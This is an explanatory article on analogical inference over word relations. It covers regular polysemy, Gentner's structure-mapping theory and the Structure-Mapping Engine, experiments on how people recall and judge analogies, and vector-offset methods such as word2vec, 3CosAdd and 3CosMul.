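# Analogical inference over word relations: whether relational similarity carries over to unseen words and senses

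## What it means to carry a word relation over to a new word

Analogical inference over word relations means taking the connection between two words, or between two senses of one word, and applying it to a word that has not yet appeared in that connection. English speakers grasp an item and also grasp an idea; they get a parcel and get a joke. Someone who knows such verbs in both uses, but has only met "steal" with wallets and bicycles, can still understand "steal information" on first hearing. This example is adapted from *Systematic word meta-sense extension* (Yu, 2023), which tested whether language models (programs that learn to predict words from large amounts of text) can make the same inference. Researchers have been trying to make computers do something similar since the 1960s. Their methods have varied widely, but judging them has repeatedly been difficult because a method may seem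 to have carried a relation over when it has only picked a word close in meaning to the words in the question.

### Senses, relations and vectors

A *word sense* is one of the meanings of a word form. The textbook chapter *Embeddings* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the example of "mouse", which can mean a small rodent or the device that moves a cursor. Linguists call a word polysemous when its senses are related, as these two are. The bark of a dog and the bark of a tree are unrelated in meaning, so linguists call them homonyms.

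A *word relation* is a connection between two words or two senses, such as a dog and its bark, a country and its capital, or "chicken" the bird and "chicken" the meat. The usual test of whether someone understands a relation is the *four-term analogy*, a question of the form "A is to B as C is to what?", which researchers write A:B::C:?. For man:woman::king:?, the expected answer is "queen". The question gives one example of the relation without naming it.

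Most of the computer methods start from an *embedding*, a list of numbers (a vector) that stands for a word and that a program derives from the contexts in which the word occurs. The simplest kind just counts neighbours. Jurafsky and Martin give counts from Wikipedia for how often three words turn up near "cherry", "digital" and "information":

| Neighbouring word | near "cherry" | near "digital" | near "information" |
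|---|---|---|---|
| pie | 442 | 5 | 5 |
| data | 8 | 1683 | 3982 |
| computer | 2 | 1670 | 3325 |

The standard measure of how close two such vectors lie is *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| |w|)

The cosine is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. Dividing by the lengths keeps a frequent word from looking similar to everything merely because its counts are large. A cosine of 1 means that the two vectors point the same way, and 0 means that they are at right angles. For "cherry" and "information", the sum is 442×5 + 8×3982 + 2×3325 = 40,716, the lengths are about 442 and 5,188, and the cosine is 0.018. For "digital" and "information", the cosine is 0.996.

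Newer embeddings are shorter, typically 50 to 1,000 numbers, and a program learns them by predicting which words occur together. Their entries can be negative, so their cosines can fall as low as −1. Many are static, with one vector per word, so the rodent and the computer device called *mouse* share a vector. A *contextual embedding* represents one occurrence of a word and changes with the sentence. To get a vector for a sense, one can average the contextual embeddings of the word's occurrences in that sense, as Yu does.

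### Likeness of relations and likeness of words

Turney (2006), in *Similarity of Semantic Relations*, uses a distinction from cognitive psychology between attributes and relations to define two kinds of similarity. An attribute is a statement about one thing (X is red), and a relation is a statement about two or more (X collides with Y). *Feature similarity*, which Turney calls attributional similarity, is likeness between the properties of two words, and is high for "dog" and "wolf". *Relational similarity* is likeness between the relations in two pairs of words. The pairs dog:bark and cat:meow are highly similar in this sense, because a bark is to a dog what a meow is to a cat. The line between attribute and relation is not perfectly sharp. For example, "large" looks like a property of one thing but implies a comparison with other things.

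Many analogies have both relational similarity and feature similarity. In mason:stone::carpenter:wood, the relations match, but masons also resemble carpenters and stone resembles wood, so a method could solve the analogy by matching individual words, without using relations. Turney calls this a near analogy. In a far analogy, such as traffic:street::water:riverbed, relational similarity is high and feature similarity is low. Traffic flows over a street as water flows over a riverbed, closely enough that mathematical theories of traffic flow are based on the comparison, but traffic is not like water, and a street is only moderately like a riverbed.

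A sceptic could still reply that the first kind of similarity is just the second kind added up. *The Latent Relation Mapping Engine* (2008) puts the objection as a formula: the relational similarity of a:b and c:d is nothing more than the feature similarity of a and c plus that of b and d. Turney had already tried out essentially this rule on 374 multiple-choice analogy questions from the SAT, the American college entrance exam. For each candidate answer he averaged the two feature similarities and picked the highest:

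score(A:B::C:D) = ½ (sim(A, C) + sim(B, D))

He tested the rule with six existing measures of feature similarity. It answered between 27% and 35% of the questions correctly, compared with 20% for guessing among five choices. A method that compared relations, by counting the short phrases that join the two words of each pair in web pages, reached 47%, and college-bound students average about 57%. So the exam has enough near analogies for feature similarity to beat guessing, but not enough for it to match the relational method. Based on this and later experiments, the survey *From Frequency to Meaning* (2010) concludes that relational similarity does not reduce to feature similarity.

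That conclusion seems right for far analogies, where the words are dissimilar by design. The measurement is weaker evidence for it than it appears, since a better measure of closeness would presumably have scored higher than those available in 2006. The 35% score is still notable because the method that achieved it did not model relations at all.

Words can be close in more than one sense. Turney counts "bee" and "honey" as having feature similarity because both are found in hives, although a bee is not like honey. Jurafsky and Martin call such cases relatedness rather than similarity, and give "coffee" and "cup" as an example. The cosine between two embeddings can reflect both, in proportions that depend partly on how much text around each word the program looks at. With two words on either side, the nearest neighbours of "Hogwarts" are other fictional schools, whereas with five they are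 "Dumbledore" and "Malfoy".

### Relations between the senses of one word

"Grasp an item" and "grasp an idea" use two related senses of "grasp". When several words share the same relation between senses, it is called *regular polysemy*. Most later work cites the definition in Apresjan's *Regular Polysemy* (1974), a study of Russian. By this definition, a word A with two meanings is regularly polysemous if at least one other word B has two meanings that differ from each other "in exactly the same way". Temerko, Garcia and Gamallo (2025) quote the definition in *A Continuous Approach to Metaphorically Motivated Regular Polysemy in Language Models* and illustrate it with "chicken" and "salmon", which can each mean an animal or its meat. Their counterexample is "star", which can mean a body in the sky or a celebrity. They know of no other English word with this extension.

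Apresjan's definition requires only one other word to show the same pattern, so a pattern with two members counts as regular just as one with two hundred does. Several linguists therefore now measure regularity by degree. *The regularity of polysemy patterns in the mind* (Lombard, Ulicheva and colleagues, 2024) counted how many English nouns with a pattern's base sense also have its extended sense. Of about 4,100 words for animals, 109 (2.7%) also name a kind of person ("pig", "shark", "fox"). Of 858 words for physical properties, 181 (21%) also name a psychological one ("depth", "acidity"). Both patterns are regular by Apresjan's definition, but the second is a much safer basis for guessing what a new word can mean. Even a familiar pattern has gaps. English "tin" names both a metal and a container made of it, whereas French *étain* names only the metal.

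Words gain new senses in two main ways. *Metonymy* extends a word to something associated with its old sense, such as the contents of a container in "he drank the whole glass". *Metaphor* works by analogy between unlike things, as when the part that holds up a table is called its leg. Turney shows that metaphors can be rewritten directly as four-term analogies, so that "Inflation is eating up our profits" becomes animal:eat::inflation:reduce. The border between metonymy and metaphor is not always clear. Barque (2025), in *Is metonymy really more regular than metaphor?*, discusses the French *araignée*, "spider", which also names a kitchen strainer. The strainer looks like a web, so the word moves by association from the animal to its web and then by resemblance to the tool. Barque classifies such cases as metaphor.

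Linguists long associated regular patterns of meaning with metonymy, and 47 of the 50 noun patterns that Apresjan listed are metonymic. Barque counted 43 metonymic patterns and 33 metaphorical ones among nearly 3,000 common French nouns, and the two kinds had the same average regularity (0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1). Metonymic senses stay close, as with a chicken and its meat, while metaphor can link senses as different as an idea and an object in the hand. Closeness of meaning can therefore help a good deal in predicting new metonymic senses but should help much less with metaphorical ones, even though Barque found metaphorical patterns just as regular on average.

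### The steps of an analogical inference

*Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations* (Levy and Goldberg, 2014) points out that solving a four-term analogy requires inferring the relation between the first two words and applying it to the third. A program also has to choose its answer from a set of candidates. That makes three operations: representing the known relation, applying it to the new word, and choosing an answer. For "steal", the speaker starts with a relation between handling objects and handling information, which "grasp" and "get" exemplify. The speaker applies this relation to "steal", a verb they know only with objects, and chooses a reading such as "obtain without permission" over one in which someone physically carries something away.

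Methods differ most in how they represent the relation. In the tradition of Dedre Gentner's structure-mapping theory, a person writes it as a logical statement, such as revolve(planet, sun). Other methods subtract one word's vector from the other's, or count the phrases that link the two words in text ("X of Y", "Y for X"). Nobody writes the relation down for a large language model, and experiments have to test whether the model represents it at all. Representations built by hand can be too narrow. Argus, a 1965 program that used a small network of word meanings, could solve only the analogy questions its programmer had anticipated.

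Applying the relation to a new word makes the result an inference rather than a lookup. With vectors, this can be as simple as adding the difference between A and B to C. In a multiple-choice test, each option already contains a complete second pair, so the program only has to find the pair whose relation is most similar to that of the first.

The set of candidate answers affects what a score means. Turney's exam questions have five options, so chance gives 20%. Yu's models chose among 100 candidates, where chance gives 1%. Levy and Goldberg's program searched a vocabulary of 189,533 words, which makes a correct guess by chance practically impossible. Closeness in meaning can also interfere most in an open search, because the vocabulary contains many words that resemble the question words but stand in the wrong relation to them. When the options are fixed in advance, the difficulty depends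 on the wrong answers. If only the right answer is close in meaning to the question words, a measure of closeness alone will find it.

### Four meanings of "unseen"

Researchers say that a method generalises to unseen items, but the unseen thing may be a pair, a word, a sense or a relation.

The mildest case is a new pair of known words. Levy and Goldberg dropped every test question containing a word that occurs fewer than 100 times in Wikipedia, which removed 882 questions from one set and 286 from another. Every remaining word therefore had a well-trained vector, and the program had to connect words that nobody had explicitly paired for it. Even the pairing may not be strictly new, since "king" and "queen" appear side by side in many Wikipedia articles.

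A new word is harder because a static embedding method such as word2vec has no vector for a word absent from its training text. Jurafsky and Martin describe one way around this, fastText, which learns vectors for fragments of spelling ("whe", "her" and "ere" for "where") and adds them up to get a vector for an unfamiliar word. This helps with an unusual form of a familiar verb, but less with "ongchoi", their example of a word that a reader can place only from its surroundings. The surrounding text describes ongchoi as delicious sautéed with garlic and superb over rice, as spinach and chard might be, so it is probably a leafy green.

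A known word can also take on a new sense, as in "steal information". Lombard, Huyghe and colleagues (2023), in *Regular polysemy and novel word-sense identification*, call such senses semantic neologisms, and their French participants recognized new metaphorical senses as new more readily than metonymic ones. In the English experiment of 2024, people found invented senses such as "the knee of a mountain road" more acceptable when they followed an existing pattern (here, body part to part of an object), especially a highly regular one. Invented senses are also useful for testing models, because a model that handles "grasp an idea" may only be repeating a use it has read thousands of times. On one account that Turney cites, people likewise recall conventional metaphors from memory and work out only the novel ones. Temerko and colleagues used invented senses partly to rule out such recall in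 models, and Yu got a similar effect by training models on text in which the two uses of a verb appeared as two unconnected words.

New relations are the least common case in the experiments. Yu's test words had to take on senses that were new for them, but the model had already read other words that made the same shift, so the relation was familiar. The relation itself is new in "unicorn" for a startup worth more than a billion dollars, which Lombard and colleagues give as an irregular extension. On their account, no other English word has gone from animal to company, so a person who meets this use for the first time has no pattern to rely on. A reader who has just learned it and then sees a struggling startup described as a "donkey" has to carry over a relation with only one known example.

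## Structure mapping: matching systems of relations

A person who knows only one example of a relation has to decide which facts about that example to carry over to a new case. A pupil who hears that an atom is like the solar system should conclude that electrons revolve around the nucleus, not that the nucleus is yellow. *Structure-Mapping*, by the psychologist Dedre Gentner (1983), proposes rules for this choice that depend on the form of what a person knows, whatever the subject. The theory later became the basis for a computer program that can reach a conclusion nobody entered into it.

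### Which facts an analogy carries over

Gentner represents a person's knowledge as objects with attributes, such as yellow(sun), and relations, such as revolves-around(planet, sun). Some relations connect whole statements, and Gentner calls these higher-order:

cause(attracts(sun, planet), revolves-around(planet, sun))

The familiar side of an analogy is the *base* (here the solar system), and the side it explains is the *target* (the atom). To interpret the analogy, a person pairs the sun with the nucleus and the planet with the electron, drops the attributes, and tries to keep the relations, so that revolves-around(planet, sun) becomes revolves-around(electron, nucleus). In their review of the theory, Gentner and Forbus (2025) list two conditions on the pairing. *One-to-one correspondence* means that each element on one side pairs with at most one element on the other. Under *parallel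 connectivity*, if two statements correspond, the things they are about must also correspond. Matching the two revolves-around statements therefore requires pairing planet with electron.

Gentner uses an arithmetic example to argue for dropping attributes. People accept 3:6::2:4 because the second number is twice the first in both pairs. They do not think it a better analogy than 3:6::200:400, although 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200. A rule that adds up the similarity of matching terms, like the one Turney tried on the SAT questions, would score 3:6::2:4 higher.

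But people do not keep every relation either. The sun is more massive than a planet and also hotter, and the two statements have the same form, yet only the first carries over to the atom. Gentner explains this with the *systematicity principle*: a relation is more likely to carry over if it belongs to a connected system of relations that fits the target. For the sun and a planet, the system looks like this:

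F = G·m₁·m₂ / R² = m₁·a₁ = m₂·a₂

F is the force of gravity between the two bodies, G is a constant, R is the distance between them, and m and a are the mass and acceleration of each. The force on both bodies is equal, so the lighter one accelerates more, which is why the planet revolves around the sun and not the reverse. For the atom, electric charges replace the masses in the force term and the rest of the system stays the same. Temperature is not part of this system. The pupil needs some sense that force, mass and motion depend on each other, but does not need to know the equations.

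The principle refers only to how statements connect. Gentner considered a rule that favours causes directly, but rejected it because analogies can also carry over non-causal systems. The principle still usually favours causal knowledge, since such knowledge tends to contain more layers of connected statements. Because the principle is purely formal, it also allows an analogy to carry over something false, as real analogies often do.

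People do seem to choose this way. In the experiments in *Systematicity as a Selection Constraint in Analogical Mapping* (Clement and Gentner, 1991), participants judged that a matching fact mattered more to an analogy when it was connected to other matching facts. When an analogy allowed two predictions about the target, they chose the one linked to the shared system.

### Analogy, literal similarity and mere appearance

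Gentner classifies comparisons by how many attributes and how many relations the two sides share:

| Comparison | Shared attributes | Shared relations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal similarity | many | many | The K5 solar system is like our solar system |
| Analogy | few | many | The atom is like our solar system |
| Abstraction | few | many | The atom is a central force system |
| Mere appearance | many | few | A sunflower looks like the sun |
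| Anomaly | few | few | Coffee is like the solar system |

Abstraction and analogy have the same entries in the table but differ in the base. The solar system has many attributes that the pupil must leave behind, whereas "central force system" has almost none. The difference between analogy and literal similarity is a matter of degree, since two things that share relations can share any number of attributes. Gentner and Markman (1997), in *Structure Mapping in Analogy and Similarity*, suggest that people use the same process of alignment for both. Gentner also regards most metaphors as analogies, with exceptions such as "she's a giraffe", which transfers only tallness.

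In structure mapping, "literal similarity" means a match in both attributes and relations. Later work on word meaning often uses the term for feature similarity alone, which is nearer to Gentner's "mere appearance". A program that detects literal similarity in Gentner's sense has therefore detected shared relations, but one that detects feature similarity may not have. Turney calls mason:stone::carpenter:wood a near analogy, but Gentner would call it a literal similarity.

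### How the Structure-Mapping Engine reaches a new conclusion

Falkenhainer, Forbus and Gentner (1989), in *The Structure-Mapping Engine*, turned the theory into a program. It takes two descriptions, each a list of objects and statements, and works out every consistent way of matching them. Their main example compares water flowing through a pipe from a beaker to a vial with heat flowing along a bar from hot coffee to an ice cube. The two descriptions contained the following statements:

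| Water flow (base) | Heat flow (target) |
|---|---|
| flow(beaker, vial, water, pipe) | flow(coffee, ice cube, heat, bar) |
| greater(pressure(beaker), pressure(vial)) | greater(temperature(coffee), temperature(ice cube)) |
| cause(the greater pressure, the flow) | |
| greater(diameter(beaker), diameter(vial)) | |
| liquid(water), flat-top(water) | liquid(coffee), flat-top(coffee) |

The target has no statement about what causes the heat to flow.

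The engine first lists every local match, meaning every pair of items that could correspond. Two relations can match only if they have the same name, so "greater" can match "greater" but not "flow". Objects, and quantities such as pressure and temperature, can match under different names when they fill the same place in matching relations. This produces 14 local matches, some of which contradict each other. Water pairs with heat because both flow, and also with coffee because both are liquids with a flat top. The temperature difference pairs with both the pressure difference and the difference in diameter.

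**Consistent merging.** The engine then combines local matches into the largest sets that respect one-to-one correspondence and parallel connectivity, which produces three sets. The first matches pressure with temperature, the two flows with each other, the beaker with the coffee, the vial with the ice cube, water with heat, and the pipe with the bar. The second matches diameter with temperature. The third contains only the match between water and coffee and their two shared attributes. The flow match is grouped with pressure instead of diameter because a cause statement in the base connects pressure to flow.

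**Candidate inferences.** For each set, the engine looks for statements in the base that are connected to the matched part but have no counterpart in the target. In the first set it finds the cause statement. It replaces each item with its partner and proposes:

cause(greater(temperature(coffee), temperature(ice cube)), flow(coffee, ice cube, heat, bar))

In other words, the heat flows because the coffee is hotter than the ice cube. The engine's input did not include this fact. The other two sets produce no inferences.

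To score the sets of matches, the program gives each local match some evidence of its own, for example when two relations have the same name. Each match also passes 80% of its evidence down to the matches between the things it connects. This implements systematicity, because an item that takes part in more matched structure collects more evidence. The beaker–coffee match gets 0.93 because several matched relations involve the beaker, while the pipe–bar match gets 0.63 because the pipe appears only in the flow. A set's score is the sum over its matches. The first set scores more than one and a half times as high as the diameter set (3.94), and the pairing of water with coffee scores lowest (2.44).

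Falkenhainer and colleagues ran this example with their literal similarity rules, which show all the steps. Their analogy rules ignore attributes that play no part in a larger structure, so they would not produce the third set.

The cause statement is a good model of what it means to generalise a relation. The engine already had a cause relation in the water description, and it inferred that the same relation holds between two facts about heat because everything around it matched. In the same way, a speaker who knows how "grasp" works with items and with ideas can conclude something about "steal". The conclusion might be wrong, though. Falkenhainer and colleagues call each inference a surmise and leave the checking to other programs.

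If the heat description had not mentioned flow at all, the engine would also have proposed a flow, with two invented objects standing in for the heat and the bar.

### What people recall and what they judge sound

The engine is given both descriptions, but a person usually has to think of the base first. Researchers have studied how people recall a base and how they match it to the target, and the results differ.

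Gentner and Toupin (1985), in *Systematicity and Surface Similarity in the Development of Analogy*, studied the mapping itself. They read stories to 36 children aged four to six and 36 aged eight to ten, who acted them out with toys until they needed no help. The children then acted out the same plot with new characters. In one condition, the new toys resembled the old ones in the same roles, with a squirrel replacing a chipmunk as the hero. In another, they resembled none of the old toys. In the hardest condition, the resemblances were misleading, so that the squirrel played the hero's friend and a zebra played the hero. Half the children heard versions that gave the hero a relevant trait and ended with a moral, such as a jealous cat who learns that two friends are better than one. The other half heard the same events, but the cat was strong instead of jealous and there was no moral.

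Both age groups did almost perfectly when the toys resembled their counterparts and worst when the resemblance was misleading. The older children did significantly better when the story had a moral, and planned comparisons showed that the benefit was in the misleading condition. Some corrected themselves by reasoning from the plot, such as one who said that it must be the greedy one who got stuck in the well, because he ate too much. The moral did not significantly help the younger children. This fits the *relational shift* that Gentner and Rattermann (1991) describe, in which children first attend to likeness between objects and later to relations. However, this experiment gives fairly weak evidence that the moral's effect differed by age, because the interaction between age and story type was not significant. Gentner and Toupin also could not tell whether the younger children lacked the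 ability to map systems of relations or just did not know enough about jealousy and greed.

Adults can map relations well, but often fail to think of the right example. In a series of studies, Gick and Holyoak asked people how to destroy a tumour with rays when any ray strong enough to do so would also kill the healthy flesh in its path. The answer is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. About 10% of people found it unaided, about 30% did after reading a story about soldiers who converge on a fort, and about 75% did after a hint that the story might help. Most people had the story in memory but did not connect it to the problem.

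*The Roles of Similarity in Transfer* (Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus, 1993) tested recall separately from judgement. In one experiment, 36 students read 32 short stories. A week later they read 20 new ones and wrote down any earlier story that came to mind. In one original, a hawk named Karla gives feathers to a hunter after his featherless arrows miss her, and he promises not to shoot hawks. In its analogous story, a country sells computers to a neighbour whose badly aimed missiles had missed. Another version kept a bird and a hunter but changed the plot: the bird gave the hunter feathers first, and he later shot her with them. All the matching stories shared individual events with the original, such as an attack. Separate groups rated each pair for similarity and for soundness, meaning how well one could predict one story from the other.

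| What the new story shared with the original | Original recalled | Soundness (1–5) | Similarity (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters, events and plot | 56% | 4.41 | 4.50 |
| Events and plot (the analogy) | 12% | 4.16 | 4.09 |
| Characters and events | 53% | 2.70 | 3.40 |
| Events only | 9% | 2.58 | 2.88 |

Shared characters made recall several times more likely but had no significant effect on how sound people judged the match. A shared plot raised soundness ratings but had little effect on recall. People also rated analogies as more similar to the original than stories with similar characters, so overall similarity does not explain what they recalled. In another experiment, stories that shared only characters and setting reminded people of the original 17% of the time, compared with 7% for analogies, although people rated these stories the least sound. Sharing only characters and setting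 is the closest of these conditions to the feature similarity that later researchers measure between words.

The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. In an earlier experiment with different students and fewer types of story, people recalled 44% of the originals from an analogy, rather than 12%, but they still recalled far more (78%) from stories with similar characters. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, notes that other researchers have since disputed the claim that surface features drive recall. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009), in *Reviving inert knowledge*, reported that drawing out the structure that cases share helps people retrieve past events by their relations.

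These were stories of a paragraph or more, and single words may behave differently. If the pattern holds for words, someone looking for a precedent for a new use of "steal" will probably think first of other words for taking things, even when a more distant verb is a better precedent.

### Who writes the descriptions?

The engine's conclusion about heat depended on descriptions that people had written for it. Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) considered this a fundamental flaw. In their view, most of the work of making the analogy is deciding which facts about coffee and ice to include in the description, and in what form, and the programmers had already done that. They also rejected the defence that a separate module could one day supply the descriptions. They argued that perception and mapping cannot be separated even in principle, because how a person perceives a situation depends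 on what the person is comparing it with. Their own program builds its descriptions while it maps.

The 1989 paper gives some support to this objection. Falkenhainer and colleagues point out that red(block) and color(block) = red are logically equivalent, but the engine treats them differently because the first is an attribute and the second uses a function. The engine also scores the right analogy higher partly because whoever wrote the descriptions used the word "flow" in both. If the coffee description had used "transfer" instead, the two flows would not have matched, and the pressure and diameter sets would have received equal scores.

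Gentner, Forbus and their co-workers replied that dividing analogy into stages such as retrieval, mapping and abstraction is useful, and that mapping follows the same principles in every domain, so researchers can study it without first solving perception. Forbus, Ferguson and colleagues (2017), who extended the engine for larger models, observe that one-to-one mapping and systematicity hold across tasks from visual perception to conceptual change, although the speed of comparison varies. The critics' programs also rely on hand-coding. Burns (1995), in *Fluid Concepts and Creative Analogies*, a review of Hofstadter's book, notes that the programmer writes the programs' "codelets" (small routines that perceive and match) in advance.

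The reply is a reasonable defence of studying mapping separately, but it is less convincing as a defence of using the engine as evidence that relations carry over to new words. To have the engine extend "salmon" from the fish to its meat, on the model of "chicken", someone would first have to write down, in the same terms for both words, that people kill and eat the animal, and that is already most of the answer. The systematicity principle is also of little help with a single word pair, because king:queen gives one relation and not a system. Turney's Latent Relation Mapping Engine (2008) still maps whole systems, but it takes lists of words as input and finds the relations between them in a large body of text. Turney accepts that this does not fully avoid the objection.

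## Solving analogies by adding and subtracting word vectors

Structure mapping needs a description of a relation before it can carry the relation over. A geometric approach works without this description. If each word is a point in a space, the relation between two words can be represented by the arrow from one to the other, and applying it to a third word means drawing the same arrow from there.

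### Animals as points in a space

Rumelhart and Abrahamson (1973) tested this idea in *A Model for Analogical Reasoning*, forty years before it became popular in computing. They used a space of 30 mammals built by the psychologist Nancy Henley. Henley had asked people to rate the difference between the animals in every pair from 0 to 10, then used a scaling program to place the animals in three dimensions so that the distances matched the ratings. The dimensions were roughly size, ferocity and humanness.

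To solve A:B::C:?, Rumelhart and Abrahamson calculated an ideal answer, I:

I = C + B − A

The points A, B, I and C are the corners of a parallelogram, so this became known as the *parallelogram rule*. If no animal lies exactly at I, people should prefer the nearest one. For rat:pig::goat:?, with chimpanzee, cow, rabbit and sheep as the options, the best answer is cow, because a pig is much bigger than a rat and a cow is much bigger than a goat.

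In the first experiment, 35 students ranked four options for each of 30 such problems. Their first choice was the option nearest to I 71% of the time, the second nearest 18%, the third 9% and the farthest 4%. An exponential formula described the choices well, where dᵢ is the distance of option i from the ideal point:

P(option i) = exp(−α·dᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−α·dⱼ)

With one fitted number, α = 2.9, its predictions correlated at 0.93 with how many students chose each option.

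If only the ideal point matters, two problems with the same ideal point should get the same answers, even when they share no words. Gorilla:deer::bear:? and beaver:sheep::dog:? are one such pair. In a second experiment with 44 students, the answers to paired problems were similar but differed more than chance would explain (χ² = 109.7 with 60 degrees of freedom), mostly because of a few problems. The strict version of the rule therefore fails this test, but Rumelhart and Abrahamson's conclusion that the rule holds to a first approximation is fair.

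The third experiment comes closest to testing new words. Rumelhart and Abrahamson invented three animals, BOF, DAX and ZUK, and gave each an empty spot in Henley's space. Twenty-five students learned about them only through analogies. One problem was sheep:cat::BOF:?, with rabbit, chimpanzee, leopard and bear as options, and after guessing, the students learned that the answer was bear. They could then infer the BOF's position from the rule, which gives BOF = bear − cat + sheep. After up to 20 such problems per animal, the students rated how different each invented animal was from the 30 real ones. The ratings correlated with the distances in the space at 0.90 to 0.95, about as well as ratings of real animals do. The BOF's spot was between the elephant and the camel, and students typically described it as a large animal resembling a camel or a giraffe.

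So people can use known relations to place a word that is new to them. But in this space, the relation between a rat and a pig is only their differences in size, ferocity and humanness, and a relation such as "hunts" cannot be represented. All the words also came from one category.

Choosing among four animals is also easier than thinking of an answer. Peterson, Chen and Griffiths (2020) collected people's own answers and found that simple similarity to the given words predicted the full spread of answers better than the parallelogram rule did. Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, gave the same 846 problems to six language models and had 390 people rate the answers. Five of the six models scored above the human average, by at most 0.18 points on a seven-point scale, mainly because people gave a long tail of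 poor answers. Among the most common answers, the models had no advantage, but the answers that raters preferred still lay closer to the fourth corner of the parallelogram. The rule therefore seems to describe what people accept as a good analogy better than how they come up with one.

### word2vec and the Google test

Henley's method does not scale, because 30 animals make 435 pairs to rate but 100,000 words would make about five billion. Embeddings get the space from text instead. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) examined the vectors that a neural network had learned while predicting the next word in 320 million words of broadcast news. They found that the difference between two vectors, called an *offset*, was similar for "apple" minus "apples", "car" minus "cars" and "family" minus "families". They wrote 8,000 questions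 about word forms, such as good:better::rough:?, and offsets answered 39.6% of them correctly. Older count-based vectors from the same text answered at most 16.5% correctly.

Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, then replaced the network with two much simpler models, which became known as word2vec. CBOW predicts a word from the average of the vectors of the words around it, and Skip-gram predicts the nearby words from a single word. Skip-gram gives each word two vectors, one for when it is the middle word and one for when it is a neighbour. A high dot product between one word's middle vector w and another's neighbour vector c means the two words are likely to occur together.

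Calculating a probability for every word in the vocabulary at every step would be very slow. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, introduced a shortcut called *negative sampling*. For each real pair of neighbours in the text, the program draws k random words n₁ to nₖ and adjusts the vectors to increase

log σ(w·c) + Σᵢ log σ(−w·nᵢ)

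Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The program learns to tell real neighbours from random ones. The training includes no analogy questions or information about which cities are capitals.

To test the vectors, the Google team listed word pairs for 14 relations and combined pairs from the same list into questions. For example, 68 large American cities and their states produced about 2,500 questions. The full set has 8,869 semantic questions (Athens:Greece::Oslo:?) and 10,675 syntactic ones (walking:walked::swimming:?). An answer is correct only if the word nearest to B − A + C is exactly the expected one, so synonyms count as mistakes. The program may not answer with any of the three question words, and this restriction matters a great deal.

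| Vectors | Dimensions | Training words | Semantic | Syntactic | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collobert and Weston's network | 50 | 660 million | 9.3% | 12.3% | 11.0% |
| Mikolov's earlier recurrent network | 640 | 320 million | 8.6% | 36.5% | 24.6% |
| CBOW | 1,000 | 6 billion | 57.3% | 68.9% | 63.7% |
| Skip-gram | 1,000 | 6 billion | 66.1% | 65.1% | 65.6% |

Much of the improvement came from more text and longer vectors, which the simpler models made practical to train. But the choice of model also mattered. When Mikolov and colleagues trained the models with 640-dimensional vectors on the same 320 million words, Skip-gram answered 55% of the semantic questions correctly and the recurrent network only 9%.

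These results were striking in 2013 because the programs had only learned to predict neighbouring words. A smaller Skip-gram model, given copper and its symbol Cu, wrongly answered "plutonium" for uranium, and given Japan and sushi, it wrongly answered "tapas" for France. Using the average offset of ten example pairs instead of the offset of one raised accuracy by about ten percentage points. This averaging later became a method called 3CosAvg.

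### The arithmetic and a better formula

A two-dimensional example shows how the rule works. Suppose the first coordinate roughly measures royalty and the second femininity:

| Word | Vector |
|---|---|
| man | (3, 1) |
| woman | (3, 3) |
| king | (7, 1) |
| queen | (7, 2.5) |

For man:woman::king:?, the offset is woman − man = (0, 2). Adding it to king gives (7, 3). Queen is the closest word to this point, at a distance of 0.5, so it is the answer. King is 2 away and woman is 4 away. The rule works here even though the step from king to queen, (0, 1.5), is a little shorter than the step from man to woman, so the parallelogram is not exact.

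Real programs usually measure closeness by cosine instead of distance. Levy and Goldberg named the standard version *3CosAdd*. It chooses the word D in the vocabulary that maximises

cos(D, B − A + C)

They also noticed something about this formula that makes it easier to understand. If all the word vectors have length 1, then cos(D, B − A + C) is the dot product of D with B − A + C, divided by the length of B − A + C. That length is the same for every candidate D, so it does not affect the ranking. The dot product splits into three parts, and the program is really maximising

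cos(D, B) − cos(D, A) + cos(D, C)

The program therefore looks for a word that is similar to "woman" and "king" and dissimilar to "man". The formula represents the relation only as a sum of three similarities between words.

The trouble with a sum is that one large term can outweigh the others. Levy and Goldberg illustrate this with London:England::Baghdad:?. The answer should be Iraq, but 3CosAdd chooses Mosul, a large Iraqi city. These are the cosines for vectors whose entries record how strongly each word goes with each possible neighbour:

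| Candidate | with England | with London | with Baghdad | 3CosAdd | 3CosMul |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosul | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.244 | **0.244** | 0.236 |
| Iraq | 0.049 | 0.038 | 0.206 | 0.217 | **0.259** |

Iraq is more similar to England than Mosul is, since both are countries, but both similarities are tiny. Mosul's lead on Baghdad is small in proportion but large in absolute terms, so it decides the sum. Levy and Goldberg's alternative, *3CosMul*, multiplies and divides instead:

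cos(D, B) · cos(D, C) / (cos(D, A) + 0.001)

The 0.001 prevents division by zero. Multiplying similarities is equivalent to adding their logarithms, so the ranking depends on proportional rather than absolute differences. Iraq's similarity to England is 58% higher than Mosul's, while Mosul's similarity to Baghdad is only 18% higher than Iraq's. Dividing by the similarity to London favours Mosul, but Iraq still scores higher.

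| Test | Vectors | 3CosAdd | 3CosMul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google questions | count-based | 45.1% | 68.2% |
| Google questions | word2vec | 62.7% | 66.7% |
| 8,000 word-form questions | count-based | 29.0% | 56.8% |
| 8,000 word-form questions | word2vec | 54.0% | 59.1% |

The product form helps the count-based vectors far more than the word2vec vectors, and one likely reason is rescaling. Word2vec cosines can be negative, which would make a product meaningless, so Levy and Goldberg first rescale each cosine x to (x + 1)/2. This brings the ratios between cosines closer to 1. With the raw word2vec cosines for the Baghdad question, 3CosMul ranks Iraq above Mosul (0.74 to 0.69), but with the rescaled ones it ranks Mosul first again (0.87 to 0.83).

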